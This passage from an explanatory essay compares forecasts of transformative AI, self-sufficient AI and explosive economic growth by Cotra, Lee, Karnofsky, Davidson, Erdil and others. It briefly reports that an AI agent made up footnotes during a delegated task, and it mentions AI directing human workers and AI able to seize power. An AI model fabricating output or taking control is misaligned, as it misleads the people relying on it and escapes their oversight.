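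Cotra and Lee debated that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, so his probability for the mid-2030s must also be below 10 percent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never exist.

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough, especially their hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control to pick things up without crushing them. The robots also break too often and cost too much to repair. He points to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier, and which he doesn't think needed any major technical breakthrough. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Once someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years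 to produce 100 million to a billion of them.

Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that their main weakness is probably their "brains", as it was for self-driving cars. She said better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. She asked whether forecasters should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said this would not help if a motor in the elbow wore out every week.

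Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of robots needed. If companies make 10,000 in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million by the end of 2035:

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10 million

That total would be enough if, as Cotra suggests, an AI civilisation of reasonable size needed millions of bodies, but it would be a tenth of the lowest number Lee mentions. If production tripled every year instead, the total would be about 295 million. All of these robots would have to be good enough to do the work, which Lee doubts.

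Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap, specialised machines and to hire a person for the rest, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings or fixing problems at a particular mine in Chile. These tasks are so widely scattered that he thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand would be enough. She expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from one broad set of training data.

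Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this knowledge beforehand, since automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, or that AI could become good enough at trial-and-error learning to work it out. Her first answer requires workers and AI to overlap for some time, so it depends on when factory automation begins.

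Lee doubted that factory owners would gain much from replacing their staff, because most routine work in chip factories is probably automated already and wages may not limit output. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answered that demand for AI chips exceeds what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and that new factories elsewhere struggle to find trained people. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but still thought the main obstacle might be a shortage of expertise rather than of workers.

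Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, for example if very capable systems designed tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee did not rule this out but said it might take decades. This disagreement is harder to settle than the one about robots, because there would be no growth in robot production to track.

### What Lee expects of AI's cognitive abilities

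Lee's doubts are mainly about the physical world. Cotra cited a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years but lacked the bodies, and he didn't dispute this during the debate. People rarely say they wouldn't be surprised by something they consider less than 10 percent likely. Lee therefore probably gives a cognitive milestone by the mid-2030s more than a 10 percent chance, but he clearly gives self-sufficient AI less than that.

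If, for example, he gave the cognitive milestone a 30 percent chance and thought self-sufficiency required it, he would have to put the chance that the robot bodies and factories would follow by the same deadline at less than one in three. That fits easily with his belief that building enough robots would take 10 to 20 years even after a successful prototype.

He also accepted a milestone between the two, in which AI would make all of a society's important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces would carry out its instructions. He thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse.

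According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil separates the milestones in a similar way. In November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, which implies a probability below 50 percent by 2035. That probability is probably at least 10 percent, because such an explosion would contribute 10 percentage points even if full automation followed by 2035 only half the time.

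| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI research parity and AI production parity | above 50% |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | about 50% or more |
| Greenblatt | AC and AI research parity | above 50% |
| Greenblatt | TED-AI; AI stack and conflict parity | slightly above 50% |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | at least 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | below 50% |
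| Lee | Cognitive abilities for self-sufficient AI | no figure, but it would not surprise him |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | below 10% |

The choice among these milestones no longer determines whether Cotra's and Greenblatt's probabilities reach ten percent by 2035. It does for Lee, who expects capable AI to arrive long before there are enough machines for it to control.

### Changing views and shared influences

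Four people are too few to represent any profession, and people who publish detailed AI forecasts are probably more interested in early dates than most people are. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks a larger group made up of 13 individuals, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. Most moved their medians earlier between 2023 and 2025, though several moved them later during 2025, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

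FutureSearch finds this worrying, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. The shared pattern also suggests that the forecasters react to the same news. Their reversals in 2025 and 2026 moved their medians by years, about as much as Cotra's median moves when the milestone changes from research parity to production parity.

The tracker is less useful for comparing milestones. Its title refers to *all* cognitive labour, but its working definition is that *most* purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than people offer. The author admits that applying even this definition to some of the forecasters is a bit of a stretch. Greenblatt has given the same median date for two different milestones. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's spring update, he gave early 2031 as his median for *full automation*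 of AI research. In his post, early 2031 is his median for *parity*, which is easier to reach. He explained that he had moved towards slightly later dates after thinking more carefully.

Several of these forecasters also advise one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her November post, and she, Kokotajlo and Lifland had all commented on Greenblatt's post about Anthropic's prediction. Their agreement that AI research will probably be automated by 2035 is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among four people who had never spoken. The gap between one person's dates for different milestones is less vulnerable to this problem, but forecasters can also influence each other's gaps. Greenblatt took the idea of parity from Cotra and published his medians beside hers, and both expect AI to master research before factories.

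## Forecasts of explosive economic growth

Lee expects AI to be capable of most intellectual work long before factories and mines can run without people. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public how capable AI would be by the end of 2030 and how fast the US economy would grow. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it.

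The survey's three scenarios were nearly the same as LEAP's, and all concern what AI can do rather than how widely it is adopted. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day but rarely finds a new solution to a hard problem. In the moderate one, it is a collaborator that can do almost any programming job of up to five days and write a novel that a publisher would accept with normal editing, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, as in LEAP's, AI can surpass the best human workers.

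Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030. This avoids LEAP's problem with shares of a vote, but respondents were still forecasting the panel's judgment. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4 percent. Yet the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years.

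| Group | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | One in ten chance of at least this, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

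The probabilities in the first column are averages, and the growth rates are medians of yearly figures. On average, every group gave the rapid scenario more than a ten percent chance of happening by its deadline, which is five years before the mid-2030s. Even if that scenario came true, no group forecast yearly growth close to 30 percent.

### What the survey implies for 2035

Karger and colleagues did not ask about the 2030s, but they projected US output by assuming that growth changes steadily between the two periods. For 2035, the same method suggests that the median economist would see a one in ten chance of growth above roughly 4.4 percent a year, or roughly 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. For AI experts, the thresholds are about 4.8 and 7.6 percent.

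The typical respondent in every group therefore gave less than a 10 percent chance to US growth of even 5 percent a year around 2035. AI experts disagreed among themselves more than economists did. A quarter of them thought growth in the late 2040s had at least a one in ten chance of averaging 10 percent or more, whatever happened to AI by 2030. For the mid-2030s, however, an expert at the lower edge of that quarter would give a one in ten chance to growth of roughly 8 percent or more.

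Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that generative AI will raise US output by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035. Explosive growth would add twenty times as much in a single year.

Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

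### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for growth up to 2030. Disagreement about growth under a given AI scenario accounted for 16.1 percent of it, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

The second figure is so small partly because most economists expect rapid progress to add little to growth. An economist at the lower quartile gave the rapid scenario a 6.7 percent probability, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20 percent. If both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. But the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

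When LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent probability, twice as much as in the original survey, but the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was again 2.5 percent. This suggests that convincing economists AI will advance quickly would not lead them to expect fast growth.

The superforecaster Peter McCluskey took part in both surveys, and his forecasts were far from the consensus. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he reports that his LEAP answers gave a 49 percent chance of rapid progress and US growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, with an 80 percent interval of 11 to 85 percent. Twenty years of growth at 32 percent would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at the economists' 2.5 percent.

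McCluskey gives no figure for 2035. He thinks the economic effects of AI will become obvious around early 2030 and that growth is more likely to speed up than to slow down, so he probably thinks the chance of a year of 30 percent US growth by 2035 is well over ten percent.

He doubts that the survey can separate views about AI from views about economics for dates so far ahead. The scenarios stop at 2030, and he expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to then was moderate or rapid. Two respondents could therefore agree about 2030 but picture very different AI in 2045. He also argues that adoption depends on AI's ability, because sufficiently capable AI could start and run new companies instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. This is a good objection to the 2050 results, though it is weaker for 2030.

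McCluskey also wonders whether the people at AI companies who see the largest effects were too busy to answer. The organisers' list had about 2,200 AI industry staff before they removed duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

### How AI could cause explosive growth

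A company can use its profits to build more machines, but it can't build more people. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine what would happen if AI removed that limit. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI becomes able to do people's work, so money can buy labour as well as machines.
2. The extra labour produces more output, and companies invest part of it in still more AI and machines.
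3. Some of the AI does research, which raises the output of everything else.

The second step might be enough without the third. Let c be the cost in dollars of building an AI that does one worker's job, and s the share of output that the economy invests. With no improvement in technology, growth exceeds 30 percent a year in Erdil and Besiroglu's model if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put c, the cost of enough computing hardware to match a human brain, at around $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and an estimate of the brain's computing power. The economy would then need to invest 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But computing costs have been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold difference disappears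 in a little over eight years.

The estimate leaves out robots. An industrial robot costs roughly $100,000, so if half of all AI workers needed one, the average cost per AI worker would be $65,000 and the required investment would rise to 56 percent of output. Robots might become much cheaper, or each might replace several shifts of workers. Even so, the added cost shows why Lee's question about robot bodies matters more for growth than for AGI.

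The third step makes growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate in which doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent (a factor of 2^0.32), even though good ideas get harder to find. An economy that doubled its machines, its AI workers and its research would therefore produce about 2.5 times as much, so it could complete the next doubling sooner.

Two newer models add data to this loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), higher output pays for more computing power and data collection, which can relieve shortages that would otherwise stop AI from improving. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), building up data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but building up both can give runaway growth. This is because more data lets machines take over more tasks, and more capital lets them do more of each.

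Growth could also be explosive for a while without accelerating for good. If AI makes some tasks almost free, people can move to the tasks that remain. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't do. With fairly severe bottlenecks between tasks, near the pessimistic end of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu find plausible, output rises by a factor of

1 / f²

Automating 90 percent of tasks would multiply output by 100, and automating half would multiply it by four. Whether either counts as explosive growth depends on how quickly it happens. A fourfold rise over five years is growth of more than 30 percent a year, but over twenty years it is about 7 percent a year. Both figures assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, so they overstate the gain while computing power is scarce.

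### Bottlenecks, construction and regulation

Economists who doubt explosive growth usually point to tasks that AI can't do. If every product needs some human work, output can't grow much faster than that work does, however cheap the rest becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier work that, for this reason, treats full automation as the condition for explosive growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the idea to physical tasks. If any essential physical task remains impossible to automate, human labour is still necessary even with unlimited computing power.

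Researchers disagree about how strict this condition is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the literature, describes models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which slowly improving human labour holds growth back. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about pace, which matters more for a 2035 deadline than for a 2100 one.

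Growth also requires building more computing capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Companies have built much more since, but each further doubling needs chip factories, power plants and data centres that take years to finish.

Governments could also hinder explosive growth by limiting the training of large models or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation would block such growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and the restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades. They compare AI to the machines of the industrial revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took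 machines and workers abroad until Parliament ended the restrictions in the 1840s.

This argument is much weaker for the mid-2030s. The English ban failed, but it lasted for decades. Regulation would only have to delay explosive growth by a few years to push it past 2035.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. Karger and colleagues describe this as the chance if AI can broadly replace human labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu's introduction presents it as the chance of both widespread automation and the explosive growth that follows. On that reading, the chance of explosive growth *given* automation must be at least as high, and is probably higher. Davidson's 2021 report was more cautious, tentatively giving explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary.

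Neither forecast gives a figure for 2035. Spreading Erdil and Besiroglu's 50 percent evenly from the end of 2023 to 2100 would give a probability of about 8 percent by the end of 2035, but an even spread is arbitrary. The early years should get less because automation has to come first. However, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected when the paper appeared, which is a reason to give them more.

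### How fast the economy adopts AI

In a 2025 debate with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and few customers want to be test subjects. He also argued that as AI takes over some of a job's tasks, employers redefine the job around what AI can't yet do. This case for slow adoption, which he shares with Kapoor, doesn't depend on any task being impossible to automate. Narayanan expects "economically transformative effects", but gradually and over decades.

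Cotra replied that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code and work inside AI companies, and then require far less practice in each new field. She thinks today's systems are unreliable largely because they are bad at noticing their own mistakes. If that improved, companies might not have to perfect every application separately. She also said that the most conservative employers can delay the point at which AI has replaced the last worker, but not the first explosive consequences.

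That distinction supports her argument about danger more than it supports a forecast of explosive growth. A single laboratory can cause a catastrophe, but gross world product measures the output of the whole economy. If an AI sector made up 2 percent of the world economy and everything else grew by 3 percent, the sector would have to become more than 14 times as large in one year to raise world growth to 30 percent. If it made up half of the world economy, it would need to grow by only 57 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires either wide adoption or an AI sector that has already outgrown most other industries.

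Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his view if AI companies were rapidly handing over broad responsibilities to AI, including purchasing decisions and large sums of money. He said this would be strong evidence and would change his views substantially. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, which partly meets that condition, but people still supervised the work.

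Evidence from ordinary office work favoured Narayanan, at least early in the year. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, but AI's economic effects remained muted. Its author also tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI. One agent copied an article into a newsletter platform but made up the footnotes. He gave AI an even chance of doing all three by about early 2029, but expected to keep his job for some years after that by switching to work AI still did badly.

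Of the forecasters discussed here, Tyler Cowen separates AI's ability from its effect on growth most sharply. In 2025 he said that o3 was AGI, which puts his probability for that milestone at 100 percent. Earlier that year he had told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because the slow parts of the economy, including its institutions, would hold back the rest. At 3.5 percent annual growth instead of 3 percent, output doubles in 20 years instead of 23. Cowen's two views are consistent, but only because his standard for AGI is low enough for o3 to meet. It would be much harder to reconcile AGI with ordinary growth if the term meant AI that can do every job more cheaply than people can.

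### Which growth, where and for how long

Forecasts of fast growth use several thresholds, and the differences between them are larger than they look.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30% | under 3 years | 14 times |

The choice of growth threshold greatly changes the probability given by the median AI expert in the survey by Karger and colleagues. If AI progress is rapid, that expert gives growth of at least 5 percent in the late 2040s a better than even chance, and growth of at least 10 percent a chance of just under one in ten. McCluskey gives 10 percent growth a more than nine in ten chance and 30 percent growth a slightly better than even chance. He gives every threshold in the table at least a one in ten chance,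 while the AI expert does so at 5 percent growth but not quite at 10 percent.

Which economy a forecast covers also matters. Karger and colleagues asked about the United States, which produces roughly a quarter of world output. If the US economy grew by 30 percent in a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, world output would grow by about 10 percent. That would meet Nadella's benchmark but fall far short of explosive growth. Small countries can reach explosive rates without AI. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022, when its new offshore oil fields increased production.

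Metaculus forecasters' answers implied a 12 to 20 percent chance that world economic growth would reach 30 percent by the end of 2035. Because it covers the whole world, this milestone should be harder to reach than the economists', so it can't explain why the Metaculus estimates are higher. The difference must come from the forecasters or from how the questions were asked.

The length of the period matters too. Erdil and Besiroglu's rule applies to a single year, while Karger and colleagues asked for averages over five. One year at 30 percent and four at 2.5 percent average about 7.5 percent, so a five-year forecast well below 30 percent doesn't strictly rule out an explosive year. The typical economist's one in ten figure for the mid-2030s is only 4.4 percent, which leaves little room for an explosive year. Averaging 30 percent over five years by the end of 2035 would also require growth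 to take off around the beginning of 2031, whereas a single explosive year could begin as late as January 2035.

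## What a ten percent floor claims for each milestone

The best-known floor claim about AI is Holden Karnofsky's statement that TAI has at least a ten percent chance of arriving by 2036. His claim is mostly about what AI will be able to do, while the median economist's forecast of 2.5 percent growth a year is about output. Whether the two conflict depends on what he meant by TAI and how soon he expected growth to follow.

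### Karnofsky's wording in 2016 and 2021

In 2016, Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that it would be at least 1 percent. Quoting only the ten percent figure makes his claim sound firmer than he intended. He relied less on surveys than on long discussions with three researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Most of these discussions were undocumented, so he didn't expect to convince many readers.

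In *AI Timelines*, in 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI (TAI) a more than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported these figures, since nobody specialised in the question. The critique *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* cites his influence on other people's timelines and priorities as a reason to examine the forecast.

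The definition of TAI had also changed, to AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". Karnofsky focused on a narrower target, PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement), which can do essentially everything that people now do to speed up science and technology. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he gave the same probabilities for something "PASTA-like enough to qualify" as TAI.

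PASTA resembles the condition about scientists in his 2016 definition, but that condition also required the resulting technology to drive a historic transition. The 2016 definition could also be met in other ways, such as by AI that does most paid work or transforms surveillance, so neither definition strictly implies the other. The phrase "PASTA-like enough" also does not specify how much of science AI would have to automate.

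The figure stayed at ten percent although five of the 20 years had passed. If Karnofsky had started with exactly 10 percent and spread it evenly over the 20 years, the chance for the remaining 15 would have been 7.7 percent:

(0.10 × 15/20) / (1 − 0.10 × 5/20) = 0.077

The 2021 claim was therefore somewhat stronger than the 2016 one, even if the two milestones were equally hard to reach. The difference doesn't show that he had changed his mind, because both figures are only lower limits.

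Karnofsky has also proposed a floor for the whole century. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he wrote that he didn't see how anyone could get below about one in three for TAI by the century's end. If that probability is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it gives only about 6 percent by the end of 2036, so a reader could accept this floor and still reject the ten percent floor for 2036.

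### Three inputs about three different events

Karnofsky drew on three estimates for 2036, each for a different milestone.

| Input | Event | Chance by 2036, as Karnofsky summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | about 20% |
| Biological-anchors model | TAI, in the sense of AI that greatly speeds up economic growth | above 10% |
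| Davidson's prior-based report | AGI: AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost | about 8% |

In a footnote, Karnofsky admitted that he had simplified by presenting these as one set of probabilities. He argued that this made his own figure cautious, because every event on the list would need AI at least as capable as PASTA. If so, PASTA must be at least as likely as each of them.

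That holds for HLMI, since machines that do every task better than people can also do the science. The survey is less helpful than it looks, however, because its result depends on how the question was worded. The 20 percent figure comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), in which a smaller group was asked about occupations instead of tasks and reached ten percent only in 2036. Karnofsky mentioned that differently phrased questions had produced much later dates, but he put the 20 percent in his table instead of the ten percent that the other wording would have given.

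His argument works less well for Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford that much. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that the model gives the probability that the necessary computing power will be attainable. Affording the computing power is an easier milestone than building TAI with it, so a floor for the first isn't a floor for the second. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament seem to have seen a difference, since their own dates for TAI were later than those Cotra's model produced from their estimates of its inputs.

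In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalled that the exercise had given her roughly a 15 percent chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. This was close to her overall view at the time. Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the model, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he valued it for setting limits on the date.

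### Whether Davidson's 8 percent contradicts the floor

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's claim. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much time, labour and computing power has gone into the field, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

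The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose the chance in the very first year was 1/N, and n years have since passed without AGI. With the setting Davidson prefers for how quickly failures should lower expectations, the chance of AGI within the next m years is

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

The mathematician Laplace's traditional rule for such problems sets N at 2. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020 and 16 to go, that gives 16/81, or about 20 percent. But the rule implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson looked at how often comparable efforts succeed, such as a serious scientific field's attempts to build an ambitious technology, and settled on an N of about 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

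Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raises this to about 8 percent, because the field has been growing fast and the coming years contain more research. Counting computing power raises it to about 15 percent. Davidson combined all three versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of about 8 percent. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

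Davidson's 8 percent is compatible with Karnofsky's floor. Davidson's AGI has to do virtually every cognitive task, so AI could transform society without meeting his definition. His figure is also a starting point that deliberately ignores how good AI systems are. Very little evidence would raise it to 10 percent. An observation only 1.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't would be enough. Karnofsky used the report as this kind of starting point when he argued that he didn't face an enormous burden of proof for his own higher figures.

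The 8 percent doesn't establish the floor either, and the two-point gap doesn't show how much easier TAI is than AGI. Davidson warned that his choice of inputs was highly subjective and might not reflect small changes in the milestone.

The estimate is also out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his figure for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent. No system met his definition by then, so 4.6 percent is the better starting point today. To raise it to ten percent, evidence would have to be about 2.3 times as likely in a world with AGI by 2036 as in a world without it. But his central case assumed that spending on computing power for the largest AI system would reach only $1 billion by 2036. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast that 80,000 Hours recorded in July, put the industry's capital spending for 2026 alone at perhaps $600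 billion. That pays for many systems, but it makes $1 billion for the largest one look far too low. A forecast for today would need updated inputs and the evidence the isolated person never learned, including AI's recent results in mathematics and programming.

### How supporters can overstate a floor

Using a forecast for a weak milestone to support a claim about a strong one is an easy mistake. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI about a 72 percent chance by the end of 2035, but AI could pass the four tests on Metaculus's list and leave society much as it was. TAI may still have at least a ten percent chance by then. But if TAI could come only after a system that passes those tests, a ten percent floor would require at least a 14 percent chance (0.10/0.72) that TAI would follow by the same date once such a system existed. Anyone using the forecast to argue for the floor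 would have to defend that figure too.

Averaging across milestones hides the same gap. Cotra's 15 percent for TAI, the survey's 20 percent for HLMI and Davidson's 8 percent for AGI average about 14 percent, which isn't the probability of any event. Averaging makes sense when several people forecast the same thing, but here the result depends on which milestones the writer includes, and adding an easy one raises it even though nobody has changed their mind. The invented forecaster who gave automated research 60 percent, transformation 25 percent and explosive growth 6 percent averages 30 percent, three times the floor, even though her forecast for explosive growth is below it.

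A floor can also appear to hold because the definition loosens after the forecast. Take someone who gives TAI in Karnofsky's original sense a 5 percent chance by 2036. She thinks that if it hasn't arrived, there is a 10 percent chance that commentators will call whatever exists by then transformative anyway. If they would also recognise the real thing, the chance that they announce TAI is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

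The announcement passes the ten percent threshold, but the event she was asked about does not. Something similar has already happened with AGI, which some people say arrived in 2025 and others think is years away.

### How critics can miss the claim

Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and cite a low probability for a strong milestone as evidence against a weaker one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* could easily be misused this way. As a commenter on the essay notes, its milestone requires that the computing power to run the AI cost no more than $25 an hour. AI that did original science for $500 an hour would not meet that requirement but might still transform the world.

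Arguments about the "most important century" can go wrong in the same way. Karnofsky considers the objection that this century probably isn't the most important one, because very few centuries can be. That objection counts against a much larger claim than TAI by 2036. The larger claim requires TAI to arrive by 2100, something other than humans as we know them to take charge soon afterwards, and whatever is in charge to be able to build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the probabilities in *Forecasting Transformative AI* gives a lower limit of about one in six for all three (2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2). A reader can find even that absurdly high and still think TAI has a ten percent chance of arriving by 2036.

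Forecasts of ordinary growth are more relevant, but a critic who uses them against a claim about ability must also argue that such ability would quickly raise growth. Karnofsky can't dismiss this argument, because he expects PASTA to push world growth to perhaps 100 percent a year or more. He accepts that steady growth is a reason for doubt, especially about TAI by 2036 or earlier. He replies that growth has accelerated over most of economic history, and he cites a projection of that pattern that reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The projection makes explosive growth seem less outlandish, but even its earliest date is seven years after the floor's deadline. Someone who expects explosive growth to come ten years after PASTA can accept both Karnofsky's floor and the economists' forecasts for the mid-2030s.

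Critics can also tighten a definition after the fact. If AI were doing nearly all scientific research in 2036, someone would probably object that the milestone hadn't been met because people still approved the budgets. Whether that objection is fair depends on the definition the forecaster wrote down beforehand.

### The case for each milestone

Karnofsky chose to forecast impact because he was deciding where to give money and wanted to compare causes by how many people they affect and how deeply. For that purpose, the form the AI takes is unimportant. He also wanted to include narrower systems because their risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. With this definition, though, people may not agree that a transformation has happened until it is too late to prepare for it. They would also have to agree that AI was its main cause, and historians still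 argue about what caused the industrial revolution.

Test-based definitions appeal to people who want an answer anyone can check, but the tests that are easiest to mark also tend to be the ones AI companies can train for best. As Wiblin explains, a model can make many attempts at a problem, software can check the answers, and training can reinforce whatever worked. AI may therefore reach a milestone made up of such problems well before it can do messier work. Wiblin thinks that models put in charge of a real café and a real shop in experiments have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody has a good measure of whether the gap between tidy and messy work is shrinking.

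Automated AI research interests people who want early warning because it could come before most effects on the wider economy and might bring the other milestones closer. In July 2026 Wiblin said full automation that year would shock him, but he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He also saw a very real chance of a slower path taking until the mid-2030s.

The warning could be a false alarm. If research depends mainly on computing power for experiments, a company might replace its staff with AI and only double its rate of progress. Wiblin thinks the increase could also be tenfold or twentyfold, and that nobody knows which. The warning might also be hard to detect. Programming is the easiest part of the job to measure, but it takes up a shrinking share of researchers' time, and by July the best models had become too capable for METR's set of tasks to measure. Wiblin quotes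 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March: "We no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon."

Growth is a useful milestone because statistical agencies already measure it and it is hard to fake. A company that can pick a flattering benchmark still can't make the world economy grow by 30 percent. Anthropic's revenue shows why the broader measure is useful. It had been growing at an annualised rate of 8,400 percent when it reached $47 billion a year in May 2026, and Wiblin points out that extending this trend would take it past current world output in early 2028. But $47 billion was only about 0.04 percent of world output, so even growth that fast hardly affected the total.

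The objection to using explosive growth as a milestone is that it comes late and may not come at all. AI could become able to seize power, or help someone cause a catastrophe, while the economy was still growing at 3 percent, and the catastrophe would then reduce output. A low probability of explosive growth should therefore do little to reassure someone who worries mainly about what AI can do.

### Ord's defence of vague milestones

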